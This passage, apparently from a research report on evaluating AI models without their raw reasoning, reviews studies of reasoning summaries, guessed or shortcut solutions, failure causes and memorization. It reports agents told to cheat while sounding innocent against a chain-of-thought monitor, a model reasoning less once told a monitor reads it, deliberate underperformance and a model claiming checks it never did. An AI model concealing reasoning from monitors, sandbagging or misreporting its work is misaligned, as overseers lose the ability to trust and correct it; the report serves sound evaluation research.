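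Empty summaries may also occur beyond Astra and cyber tests. Zhang and colleagues give the typical length of GPT-5.4 mini's "non-empty" summaries, which implies that some were empty on ordinary questions.

### Comparisons of summaries with raw reasoning

Shiromani and Richter compared what a monitor, itself a language model, could detect from an agent's visible remarks, its hidden reasoning and summaries of that reasoning. They had agents based on Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek attempt 27 programming tasks, and in most runs told them to cheat and make their work sound innocent. The monitor rated how suspicious each run was from 0 to 1, once using the agent's actions and visible remarks and once using the same actions and its hidden reasoning. For GPT-5.4, the second rating used OpenAI's summary instead of the hidden reasoning.

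The researchers first used each agent's honest runs to set the monitor's threshold for that agent. At that threshold, the monitor caught all 127 cheating runs from the visible remarks, so reading the hidden reasoning could not have caught any more. They then tried flagging only runs that scored 0.5 or more. Among the runs for which they had hidden reasoning or a summary, the monitor missed 14 when it read the visible remarks. When it read the hidden reasoning or summary instead, it caught 8 of those 14: 3 of 5 with what the researchers classed as raw thinking, and 5 of 9 with GPT-5.4's summaries.

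Summaries could do far worse than raw text, or better, despite the similar figures of 60% and 56%. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 88% for the first figure and from 27% to 81% for the second. Shiromani and Richter call the results "counts, not rates". The two groups also come from different models, and one model may reason more openly about cheating than the other.

The five runs in the "raw" group came from Claude Opus and DeepSeek, but the text that Anthropic returns for current Opus models is itself a summary. The comparison may therefore include fewer than five runs with raw reasoning.

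The experiment suggests that a summary is worth requesting. Among the GPT-5.4 runs whose actions alone looked least suspicious, the monitor's average score was 0.65 when it read the summary and 0.21 when it read the visible remarks. There were only a handful of these runs, and the agents were told to make their remarks sound innocent.

A proper test would have the provider's own summarizer shorten a set of raw chains of thought, then give both versions to the same monitor. A provider could do this easily, and so could an outside evaluator with access to both versions. The UK AI Security Institute read Astra's raw reasoning in some of its tests, but the only thing it reported about the summaries was whether they arrived.

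No large published test seems to compare a provider's summaries with the reasoning behind them. The nearest substitute, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compares open-weight models' raw reasoning with their answers. The study gave the models questions with a misleading hint and checked whether they acknowledged its influence. In 55.4% of the cases where a model's reasoning acknowledged that influence, its answer did not. The figure was above 90% for two models, Step-3.5-Flash and gpt-oss-120b, though cut-off answers contributed modestly to Step-3.5-Flash's rate.

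This measures what an evaluator loses when there is no summary at all. A summarizer reads the reasoning and might keep the acknowledgment of the hint even when the answer omits it, but we lack a figure for how often that happens. The raw reasoning is also incomplete. In 11.8% of the cases in which the hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

### Visible reasoning as a substitute

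An evaluator could try to get the model to reason in its visible output instead of relying on summaries, with its reasoning mode off or at the lowest setting. Luo and colleagues tested how well four closed models perform this way. They used 80 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent for the model's own hidden reasoning at high effort ("native") and for visible reasoning ("elicited").

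| Benchmark | Model | Reasoning off | Native | Elicited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 85.0 |
| Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5 | 77.5 | 81.3 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0 | 97.5 | 91.3 |
| Mathematics | GPT-6 Astra | not available | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.0 | 33.0 | 27.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
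| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.0 | 25.0 | 23.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-6 Astra | not available | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-6 Astra | not available | 92.0 | 89.0 |

Models mostly score about as well with elicited reasoning as with native reasoning. The most informative result is GPT-5.6 Sol's in mathematics. It solved 20 of the 80 problems with no reasoning and 73 with elicited reasoning, so the visible text almost certainly helped it reach many of those answers. The match is weaker on Humanity's Last Exam, where elicited reasoning raised Opus 4.8's score by three points and native reasoning raised it by nine. On 100 questions, though, gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

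Similar accuracy doesn't show that the reasoning was the same. Opus 4.8 solved 69 mathematics problems with native reasoning and 68 with elicited reasoning, but the two methods could still have given different results on as many as 23 problems.

A model can also reach the same answer by different routes. In the example about multiples of 3 and 5, it could notice that every block of 15 numbers contains 7 multiples, count 42 up to 90, and add the 5 between 91 and 100. This also gives 47, but the model never reaches the total of 53 that it had to correct in the original run. An evaluator who read this version would learn nothing about that mistake.

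Luo and colleagues warn that the visible text might also be a justification the model wrote after reaching an answer. They could partly check for this on two open-weight models, where the elicited and native reasoning shared much of their wording and had a broadly similar structure. They couldn't make this comparison for the closed models. They also found that elicited reasoning doesn't correspond to any fixed effort setting, so an evaluator can't present it as the model's reasoning at, say, high effort.

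Visible reasoning is an especially doubtful substitute when the evaluator is looking for misconduct, because a model may reason differently when it knows that someone will read the text. In one OpenAI test, Astra had instructions to attack a decoy server. When OpenAI added only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra generated much less of it.

Elicited reasoning is also hardest to interpret for Astra. Customers can't turn off its native reasoning, so Luo and colleagues used the lowest setting, and Astra may have done some hidden reasoning alongside the visible text. The UK AI Security Institute also estimated that, without any reasoning text, Astra solves half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

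If the estimate is roughly right, Astra could write out a sound solution to a fairly hard problem even though it didn't need to write one to find the answer. Testing Astra with reasoning turned off would help identify these problems, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has run Astra this way but has no plans to offer the setting to customers.

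## Can an evaluator tell a sound solution from a lucky one?

Most benchmarks give credit for the final answer alone. A lucky solution has a correct answer but reasoning that doesn't establish it. The model may have guessed, extended a pattern from a few cases, relied on a conjecture it never proved, or made errors that cancel out. In the earlier example about multiples of 3 and 5, a model that counted 32 multiples of 3 instead of 33, and 5 multiples of 15 instead of 6, would still get 32 + 20 − 5 = 47.

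The evaluator wants to use the score to predict how the model will do on other questions, and a model that miscounts two lists will probably get the next question of that kind wrong.

### How much of a score can be luck?

Suppose a model truly solves a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest, and each guess is right with probability g. Its accuracy a is then

a = s + (1 − s)g

which gives

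s = (a − g) / (1 − g)

On a test with four options per question, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. If a model with 70% accuracy guesses blindly on every question it can't solve, it has solved (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60% of the questions. The table shows the share solved at other guessing rates, with accuracy still at 70%.

| Success rate of guesses (g) | Share truly solved (s) | Share of correct answers that were lucky |
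|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 43% |

Even on closed questions, g may differ from chance. A model that can rule out two of four options guesses right half the time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) suggests that guesses can also do worse than chance. On its proof-checking test, GPT-4o scored 23% on the full task and 51% when a plain yes or no was enough. If it had understood 23% of the proofs and tossed a coin for the others, it would have scored about 62%. Its guesses seem to have been right only 36% of the time, possibly because it accepted flawed proofs too readily.

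On open-answer questions, nobody knows g in advance. A blind guess at a ten-digit number almost never succeeds, but a model can reach the right answer without a sound solution by working out small cases, spotting a pattern, or trying values until one fits. One way to estimate g is to read the reasoning behind the correct answers and sort them into sound and lucky. The share of all questions with sound solutions is s, and g = (a − s) / (1 − s).

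### What mathematicians found in o3-mini's reasoning

OpenAI once supplied a model's raw chains of thought for mathematicians to examine. In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 of them, produced by o3-mini at its high effort setting while working on FrontierMath. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI, where Ho and Glazer work. The answers are numbers or symbolic expressions, which the problem writers tried to make impossible to guess.

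The model got 13 of the 29 problems right. The mathematicians gave more than half of these solutions the top mark of 5, for solving the problem as intended with no shortcut. They found that a "substantial minority" involved what Epoch calls cheesing, where the model essentially guesses without doing all the intended reasoning. In one case, the model formed a correct conjecture from informal work and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it.

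The readers were impressed by how much mathematics the model knew, but less so by its precision. One called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner". About 75% of the 29 texts, or roughly 22, contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. Only 16 texts led to a wrong answer, so at least about six of those with correct answers must also have contained a hallucination. An evaluator who saw only the answers would not have known about these errors.

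Suppose such a reading found that five of the 13 correct answers were lucky. Then s would be 8/29, or 0.28, and g would be 5/21, or 0.24. Guessing would have worked about as often as on a four-option multiple-choice test, even though the problems were designed to prevent it. But 13 solutions are too few for a firm estimate. If five were lucky, a standard 95% interval for the lucky share would run from 18% to 65%.

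The sample may also be unrepresentative. OpenAI ran the test with its own software, and Epoch received only some of the reasoning. The model solved 45% of the problems in the sample, but Glazer wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that it scored 11% in Epoch's own test. He was fairly sure that the public had no way to get the much higher score OpenAI had announced. Ho and colleagues also didn't examine whether the written reasoning reflected how the model produced its answers. Their study shows that experts can find guesswork in raw reasoning, but it doesn't show how often o3-mini guesses in ordinary use, let alone how often current models do.

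### Grading the written solution

An evaluator without the raw reasoning can still ask for a full solution and grade every step. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% of the problems correctly, but only 6.0% of its solutions were still acceptable when the steps were graded too. For o1, the figures were 62.5% and 8.0%.

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025), 13 expert judges graded 5,062 model-written proofs. For one set of competition problems, the study took only solutions with correct final answers and checked whether their proofs were also valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar answer accuracy, but also requiring a valid proof reduced Gemini's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each judge was wrong about 5% of the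 time. Grading error could therefore explain much of Gemini's drop, but o3's is too large for that.

However, some of o3's failed proofs may not have been lucky solutions. If a proof lacks a step, the model may never have taken it, or may have taken it in its hidden reasoning and left it out of the written proof. The judges saw only the written proof, so they couldn't tell which had happened.

In a later experiment, *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) gave models 382 competition problems and credited a solution only if the answer was right and each step was justified. When models were asked for much shorter proofs, accuracy fell by a median of 10.9 points because they skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. The request for brevity is unlikely to have made the models that much worse at mathematics, so part of the gap between answer accuracy and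 proof accuracy probably comes from how they write. The raw reasoning would help show how large that part is.

The strongest models have since become very good at written proofs. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, the best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) scored just under 5% on that olympiad. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 olympiad. The table gives MathArena's results in percent.

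| Model | Final-answer competitions | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 | 4.5 |

The columns cover different problems, so subtracting one from another doesn't give the share of solutions that were lucky. For GPT-5.5, the result would be negative. The olympiad also has only six problems.

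For the last column, the researchers altered statements from the abstracts of recent papers to make them false, then asked the models to prove them. Claude Opus 4.6 produced supposed proofs for more than 95% of them. A proof that looks complete is therefore weak evidence that a statement is true until someone has checked the proof.

Checking proofs takes a lot of work, so evaluators often use another model, and the choice of model can change the result. After human review, Claude Opus 4.6's olympiad proofs earned 47.0%. GPT-5.4 as grader gave them the same score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1% and Opus itself 58.9%. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how models grade university-level proofs, describes a gap that a lenient grader missed. A proof about a network of points and lines worked only if the network was connected, which the proof never stated. A human expert gave it half marks, while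 a model grader rated it well structured and correct.

### Shortcuts in science questions

Outside pure mathematics, a solution is often less formal than a proof, and the grader has to judge whether it derives the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) tested 11 models on hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three models then read each written solution and voted on whether it derived the answer or relied on a shortcut, such as a guessed formula. Experts with PhDs labeled 300 solutions to calibrate the panel.

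In one example of a shortcut, a model was asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% thallium by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage was right, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it hadn't ruled them out.

The table shows some of the results in percent. The last column applies the guessing formula, with derived answers counted as truly solved.

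| Model | Correct | Correct and derived | Implied success rate of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 38.0 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 33.1 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 5 |

GPT-5.5 gave slightly more correct answers than Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 derived more of its answers. An evaluator who corrected every model's score with the same value of g would have missed this, because the implied rate differs between models. Shortcuts were also more common on harder questions. Counting all solutions, right or wrong, the panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of those to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems, and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam questions.

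The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds. But not every shortcut they count is a lucky solution. In one of their examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It tested numbers near the product's sixth root for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. A whole number has only one factorization into primes, so the match proved the answer correct, even though the model had avoided the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

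### When a checked proof makes the hidden reasoning unnecessary

The best argument for evaluating a model without its raw reasoning is that an evaluator who can verify an answer doesn't need to know how the model found it. This is clearest in mathematics. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, a program checks that every step follows from fixed rules. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, even if the model found the proof by chance.

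Someone still has to make sure the formal statement means the same as the original question and that the model hasn't changed it. For its formal research problems, MathArena has a human expert check each statement, then uses a tool called Comparator to prevent models from altering the meaning through quirks of Lean's syntax.

The main drawback of requiring machine-checked proofs is that models can prove much less formally than informally. Dekoninck and colleagues report that in 2025 the best specialized model produced formal proofs for under 19% of PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of the problems they tested from the same set in ordinary language. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 proved seven of MathArena's 41 formal research problems (17.1%), but it correctly answered 74.1% of a different set of research questions that required only a final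 answer. An evaluator who accepted only machine-checked proofs would have missed most of what these models could do, though the olympiad results suggest that such limits can change within a year.

Human review can check more but takes expert time. *IMProofBench* (2025) uses research-level proof problems that mathematicians write and review. It had 77 problems when it reported that GPT-5.4 had completely solved 49%.

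Code can be checked in a similar way, because an evaluator can run a program on inputs the model has never seen. Tests don't prove the program is right, but passing enough of them makes luck an unlikely explanation. A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 36% chance of passing 20 random tests but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100. The model must not have access to the tests, or it could write code that exploits the scorer.

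Many questions have no proof to check. In a multiple-choice test, the model returns a letter, and it can write a plausible explanation for a letter it guessed. Diagnosis has the same problem even when the question is open-ended. If 60% of the patients in a test have the same common disease, a model that always names it is right 60% of the time. If guesses are right at that rate (g = 0.6), an accuracy of 70% would mean that the model had solved only a quarter of the cases. Its explanation might list the right symptoms without showing whether the model based its answer on them or on how common the disease is.

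An evaluator can learn little about the reasoning behind a forecast from a single outcome. A model that gives an event an 80% chance may have based that number on how often similar events happened, or it may have had no good reason for it. Over several hundred forecasts, an evaluator can measure whether the model's 80% predictions come true about 80% of the time. This is good evidence about the model's accuracy under similar conditions, but weaker evidence about its accuracy when conditions change.

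Having a second model question the answer also seems to work less well in some fields. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and Gemini 3.1 Pro examined the answers. In mathematics, 76.7% of the answers that emerged with high confidence were correct, compared with 27.6% of the others. In biology and medicine, the figures were 50.0% and 32.9%. On the 25 engineering questions, the high-confidence answers were correct less often than the others.

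An evaluator can also repeat a question. A model that picks at random among four options has a 1 in 64 chance of being right three times in a row. But a model may guess the same way each time, for instance because one option sounds familiar. If that guess is correct, repeating the question makes it look like knowledge.

### A sound proof can follow a lucky guess

Even a flawless proof doesn't show how the model found the answer. Ren and colleagues describe a physics problem that tests whether a model can derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope from the law of elasticity. Partway through, the model got stuck, wrote that it remembered the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. The readers could catch this because the model wrote it down. If the model had recalled the answer in hidden reasoning and then written a full derivation, its solution would have looked exactly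 like one that started from the law of elasticity. The same would be true if the model had memorized the answer in training.

This doesn't always matter. Writing a valid proof of a new result takes mathematical skill, even for a model that already knows the answer. Many olympiad problems also state what is to be proved, so there is no answer to guess.

Whether a solution is sound or lucky matters more when an evaluator wants to know if the model will get the next answer right. Suppose a model is asked for the largest number of regions a circle can be divided into by joining every pair of points on its edge with a straight line. For one to five points, the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A model that relies on the doubling will be right about five points but will predict 32 for six, where the correct answer is 31. If the test stops at five points, the model gets full marks, and it may be able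 to justify each answer by counting. Its raw reasoning would show that it was relying on the doubling pattern, which fails at six points.

The raw reasoning can also show whether a model did the checks it reported. In one of Ren and colleagues' cases, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number was 23² × 1867. A model judge accepted the claim, and a human expert found the error by doing the arithmetic. If the number had been prime, the arithmetic would have confirmed that it was, but only the raw reasoning could have shown whether the model had done the check or made it up.

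Evaluators can try to discourage guessing through their instructions. In their strictest version, Ren and colleagues told three models to state their planned derivation before solving the problem, to mark key steps as derived or guessed, and to give up if they couldn't solve it rigorously. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The instructions removed most of the correct answers that relied on shortcuts, but also some sound ones. Evaluators can use this method without access to the raw reasoning, but a reasoning model may have guessed the answer in its hidden text before it states its plan.

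## Can an evaluator tell why a model failed?

A failure can make a model look less capable than it is if something other than a lack of ability caused it, just as a lucky answer makes a model look more capable than it is.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to building tests, includes a sample task in which an agent has to fix a login program that accepts an empty password. One test checks that the program rejects an empty password, and another checks that it rejects a missing one. Suppose an agent opens the login code and adds a check for empty passwords, and then the run ends. The test for a missing password fails, so the agent gets no credit.

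At least six causes could have produced this record. The agent may not have known that the program treats a missing password differently from an empty one. It may have thought the task covered only empty passwords. It may have planned both checks but run out of tokens while reasoning about the second. The harness may have lost the second edit, for instance because it couldn't parse the request. A safety filter may have blocked the next response for discussing how to bypass a login. Or the agent may have known that the job was half done and stopped anyway.

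The table shows what each kind of evidence would probably contain.

| Cause | Raw chain of thought | Reasoning summary | Actions, results and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | A false claim that one check covers both cases | The false claim, or just "I added the check" | The same failure on most repeat runs |
| Misread task | A restatement of the task that leaves out missing passwords | Probably the restatement, because it gives the aim | Work that would be correct for a different task |
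| Reasoning allowance ran out | A plan that breaks off | The plan, perhaps without a sign that it broke off | A token count at the limit |
| Harness fault | Puzzlement at an odd result, if the model noticed it | Perhaps nothing | An error message, or a correct solution that also fails |
| Safety filter | The passage before the block, unless the provider redacts it | Perhaps nothing | A refusal label or a blank response |
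| Gave up early | A remark that the second check is still to do | The remark, if the summarizer kept it | Few steps and plenty of allowance left |

An evaluator can often identify a harness fault, a filter or an exhausted allowance without any reasoning text. The other three causes are harder to tell apart because they differ in what the model understood or decided.

The cause of a model's failures affects what its score means. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks. If all 60 failures came from missing skills, 40% is the correct pass rate. But if harness faults caused 20 of the failures, and the model would have passed those 20 tasks at the same rate as the other 80, its real pass rate is 40/80, or 50%.

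Refusals matter most in tests of dangerous skills. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute underestimated the models. Some models refused outright, and others stopped engaging without explanation. Anyone who got past the refusals would have had a more capable tool than the score indicated.

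### What evaluators found when they read transcripts

Reading transcripts has sometimes led to large changes in a score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive harness. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the gain came from the fixes and how much from the new harness.

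A fault in a task can also affect some models more than others. Anthropic describes METR tasks where the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them, so the fault distorted the ranking as well as the scores.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the largest of these transcript studies, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They searched 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for specific behaviors using Docent, a tool from the research group Transluce that has language models read the transcripts. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or an unavailable code library. On two of the benchmarks, the agent's final answer broke an explicit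 instruction in over 60% of failures.

These figures don't show how many failures each problem caused. One run can have both problems, and an agent can recover from an obstacle. On two benchmarks, almost every run had at least one failed tool call, including the successful ones. To show that an obstacle caused a failure, the evaluator has to remove the obstacle and rerun the task. Kirgis and colleagues cite one such case, in which Transluce researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

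Kirgis and colleagues also examined the airline part of τ-Bench, where an agent handles customer requests under a written policy. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where the more capable agents did worse. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were flawed. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

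On average, agents passed 20.8% of all 50 tasks on every one of five attempts, compared with 40.0% of the 25 sound tasks. This implies that they passed only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks on all five attempts. Removing tasks that agents fail will always raise a score, so the increase is meaningful only if the removed tasks really were flawed. An independent team at Amazon agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks.

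Model judges were less reliable. GPT-5 read the transcripts, policy and answer key and flagged 35 tasks, but the researchers confirmed only 23. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, and they confirmed 24. Since the flaws were in the tasks, an evaluator could confirm them from the policy, the database and the answer key without seeing a closed model's raw reasoning.

Other findings are harder to explain without the model's reasoning. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. For a closed model such as o4-mini, evaluators can't tell from the transcript whether the extra reasoning led the model to abandon a correct answer or was merely repetitive. OpenAI also doesn't disclose how many tokens each effort setting allows. Better software for reading transcripts won't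 solve this, because a log can't contain reasoning that the provider never sent. *Transect* (2026), for example, describes a tool for scanning long agent runs that works from the activity it can recover from the logs.

### Experiments with no reasoning-free baseline

An evaluator can also look for a cause by changing one condition and checking whether the failures stop. To test whether the reasoning itself causes a failure, the evaluator needs a condition in which the model doesn't reason.

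*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) used this approach to study models that answer questions about pictures, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. These models often do worse if they write out their reasoning first. With open-weight models, Zhang could read off the answer a model preferred right after the question, before it wrote anything, and compare it with the answer it gave after writing.

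In 3,014 cases, seven small open models answered correctly without writing out their reasoning but incorrectly after writing it out. In 57% of these cases, the last thing the model wrote about the shapes' positions was false. In 24%, it was true, but the model drew the wrong answer from it. For example, a model might write that F is in front of K and then answer "no" when asked whether K is behind F. In the rest, the model didn't state a position. An evaluator who saw only the answers given after the written reasoning would probably have blamed the models' vision for all of these failures.

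Zhang couldn't run the same comparison on six frontier models available through APIs. Even when asked for a direct answer at default settings, the models used hidden reasoning on 51.7% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set, so the experiment could only measure what visible writing adds to hidden reasoning. Zhang then tried the lowest reasoning setting that each API accepts.

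| Model | Calls that still used hidden reasoning at the lowest setting |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Max | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.3% on easier pictures, 29% on harder ones |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22.8% on easier pictures, 90% on harder ones |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The API rejected the setting |
| HY4 | No documented low setting |

For Astra and Opus 5.5, the setting worked best on the easier pictures, where there were few failures to explain. An evaluator could keep only the calls that used no reasoning tokens, but the sample would then depend on when the model skipped reasoning, which was probably on questions that were easy for it. Evaluators also can't assume that hidden reasoning helps. On the harder pictures, turning it on made Qwen3.8-Max slightly worse at telling which shape was in front and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash slightly better.

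If researchers can edit a model's reasoning, they can control its length. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) asked models acting as personal assistants whether to share details about a user. For example, a restaurant doesn't need the user's age, though a doctor might. To make a model reason for longer, they replaced the marker that ends its reasoning with a phrase such as "But, wait,". To stop it from reasoning, they filled in the reasoning with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished.

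Without reasoning, the three models in this experiment shared fewer of the details they should have, by an average of 10.75 percentage points. When Green and colleagues lengthened the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the models' answers protected private details better, but two of the models also withheld more of the details they should have shared. Green and colleagues think the phrases added to lengthen the reasoning made the models reconsider and become more cautious about sharing anything. An evaluator who saw only the answers might have concluded that the models didn't understand which details a doctor needs.

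This baseline wasn't perfect, because a model sometimes ignored the instruction to stop and started reasoning again. The researchers could see when this happened because all eight reasoning models in their main comparison have open weights. With a closed model, an outside evaluator can only adjust the effort settings.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

An evaluator who can't see why a closed model failed might run the same test on an open-weight model and read its reasoning. This works best when the fault is in the test. If the open model's reasoning shows that an instruction is ambiguous or a file is missing, every other model that takes the test faces the same problem.

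But some harness faults affect only one provider's models. Kapoor and colleagues found that several harnesses broke when OpenAI removed a parameter from o3 and o4-mini. Running DeepSeek's R1 through the same harnesses wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Assuming that two models fail for the same internal reason is risky, because even open models differ widely. In Zhang's study, when writing misled Qwen3-VL-8B, the model made a false statement about the picture in 96% of cases. When writing misled Molmo-7B-D, the model made a true statement but drew the wrong conclusion in 61% of cases.

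Models built on the same base model can also behave differently. Green and colleagues told models to replace personal data in their reasoning with placeholders. Two of the models, s1 and s1.1, are versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, but private data appeared in 19% of s1's reasoning texts and 78% of s1.1's. Later training presumably caused the difference, and outsiders know little about how closed models are trained.

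Zhang also tested directly whether the frontier models behave like the open ones. Zhang kept a model's written reasoning, removed its conclusion, and swapped the picture for one in which the other shape was in front. On a scale from 0 (the answer ignores the picture) to 100 (the answer always follows the picture), the seven small open models scored between 2 and 9. On a harder set of pictures, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74, GPT-6 Astra 90 and Gemini 4 Argon 92. The other three frontier models scored between 1 and 4, much like the open ones.

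Claude, GPT and Gemini behaved differently from the open models, but the experiment can't show why. The three models that stuck to their text had reasoning turned off, while Claude and Astra reasoned on most or all of the swapped pictures. Gemini doesn't report its reasoning tokens. The difference could come from the models themselves or from the hidden reasoning. Zhang found 59 pairs of easier pictures on which Astra used no reasoning tokens and still followed the picture every time. In the harder set, there were only five pairs on which Astra used no reasoning tokens, and it gave the same answer to both pictures in each.

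### Finding the cause without the reasoning

The main counterargument is that an evaluator can identify many causes of failure from actions, tool results and repeated runs. Anthropic recommends giving every task a reference solution, one known to work. If the reference solution to the login task also fails, the fault is in the test or the grader. If the agent passes with a higher token limit but keeps failing at the old one, the old limit was probably too low.

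Repeated runs also help separate bad luck from consistent failure. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

Repeating each of the 60 failed tasks in the earlier example 100 times would take 6,000 runs. Kapoor and colleagues' runs cost about $1.84 each on average, so the repeats would cost about $11,000 at that rate. Reading the reasoning from the original runs could be much cheaper.

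Some of these checks also change the task. To test whether the agent misread the login task, the evaluator could change the wording to "empty or missing passwords". But the new wording also tells the agent which case it overlooked, so an agent that didn't know the two cases differ might now pass too. Telling the agent that a test still fails, or continuing the run from the failing step, gives it a similar hint. With the raw reasoning from the first run, the evaluator could tell a misreading from a missing skill without giving any hint, provided the reasoning reflects what the model actually did.

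Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what an agent produced, since agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. This works well for deciding whether the agent passed. But to judge whether a failure was fair, Anthropic reads transcripts, which it defines as including the model's reasoning. Outside evaluators don't get that reasoning in full.

If the evaluator has confirmed that the harness works, the instructions are clear and the agent has plenty of tokens left, but the agent still fails every time, it most likely lacks the skill. But an agent that always gives up at the same point, or that deliberately underperforms, would produce the same results.

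## Can an evaluator tell whether an answer was memorized?

A model may pass a test because the question was in its training data, which an outside evaluator can't search if the model is closed.

In the simplest case of memorization, the training data contained the test item and the model recalls the answer. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool for searching very large collections of text and traces how test items get into training data. Some benchmarks reuse material already online, such as problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Quizzes and later benchmarks copy questions from older benchmarks, and blogs and papers quote them as examples. For a large majority of the contaminated items, both the question and the answer appeared word for word in the text searched.

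A model may instead recall a similar problem. If it has learned to count the multiples of 3 or 5 up to 50, it can reuse the method for 100, and most people would call that learning. But this kind of recall matters when a test is meant to measure how a model handles new problems. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which makes abstract puzzle tests, describes how the models kept explaining unfamiliar games in terms of Tetris, Sokoban, Pong and others. ARC Prize lists this as a cause of failure.

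An agent with web access can also look up the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results whose addresses reveal the benchmark's name or question numbers, pages that narrow the search by giving context for the question, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Evaluators can detect such lookups most easily, because a harness that runs the searches can log them. Anthropic checked for them in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. In one configuration, an improved filter flagged 11 problems with unintended solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the problems, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, so a model that finds a leaked answer doesn't necessarily need it.

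### What a raw chain of thought can reveal

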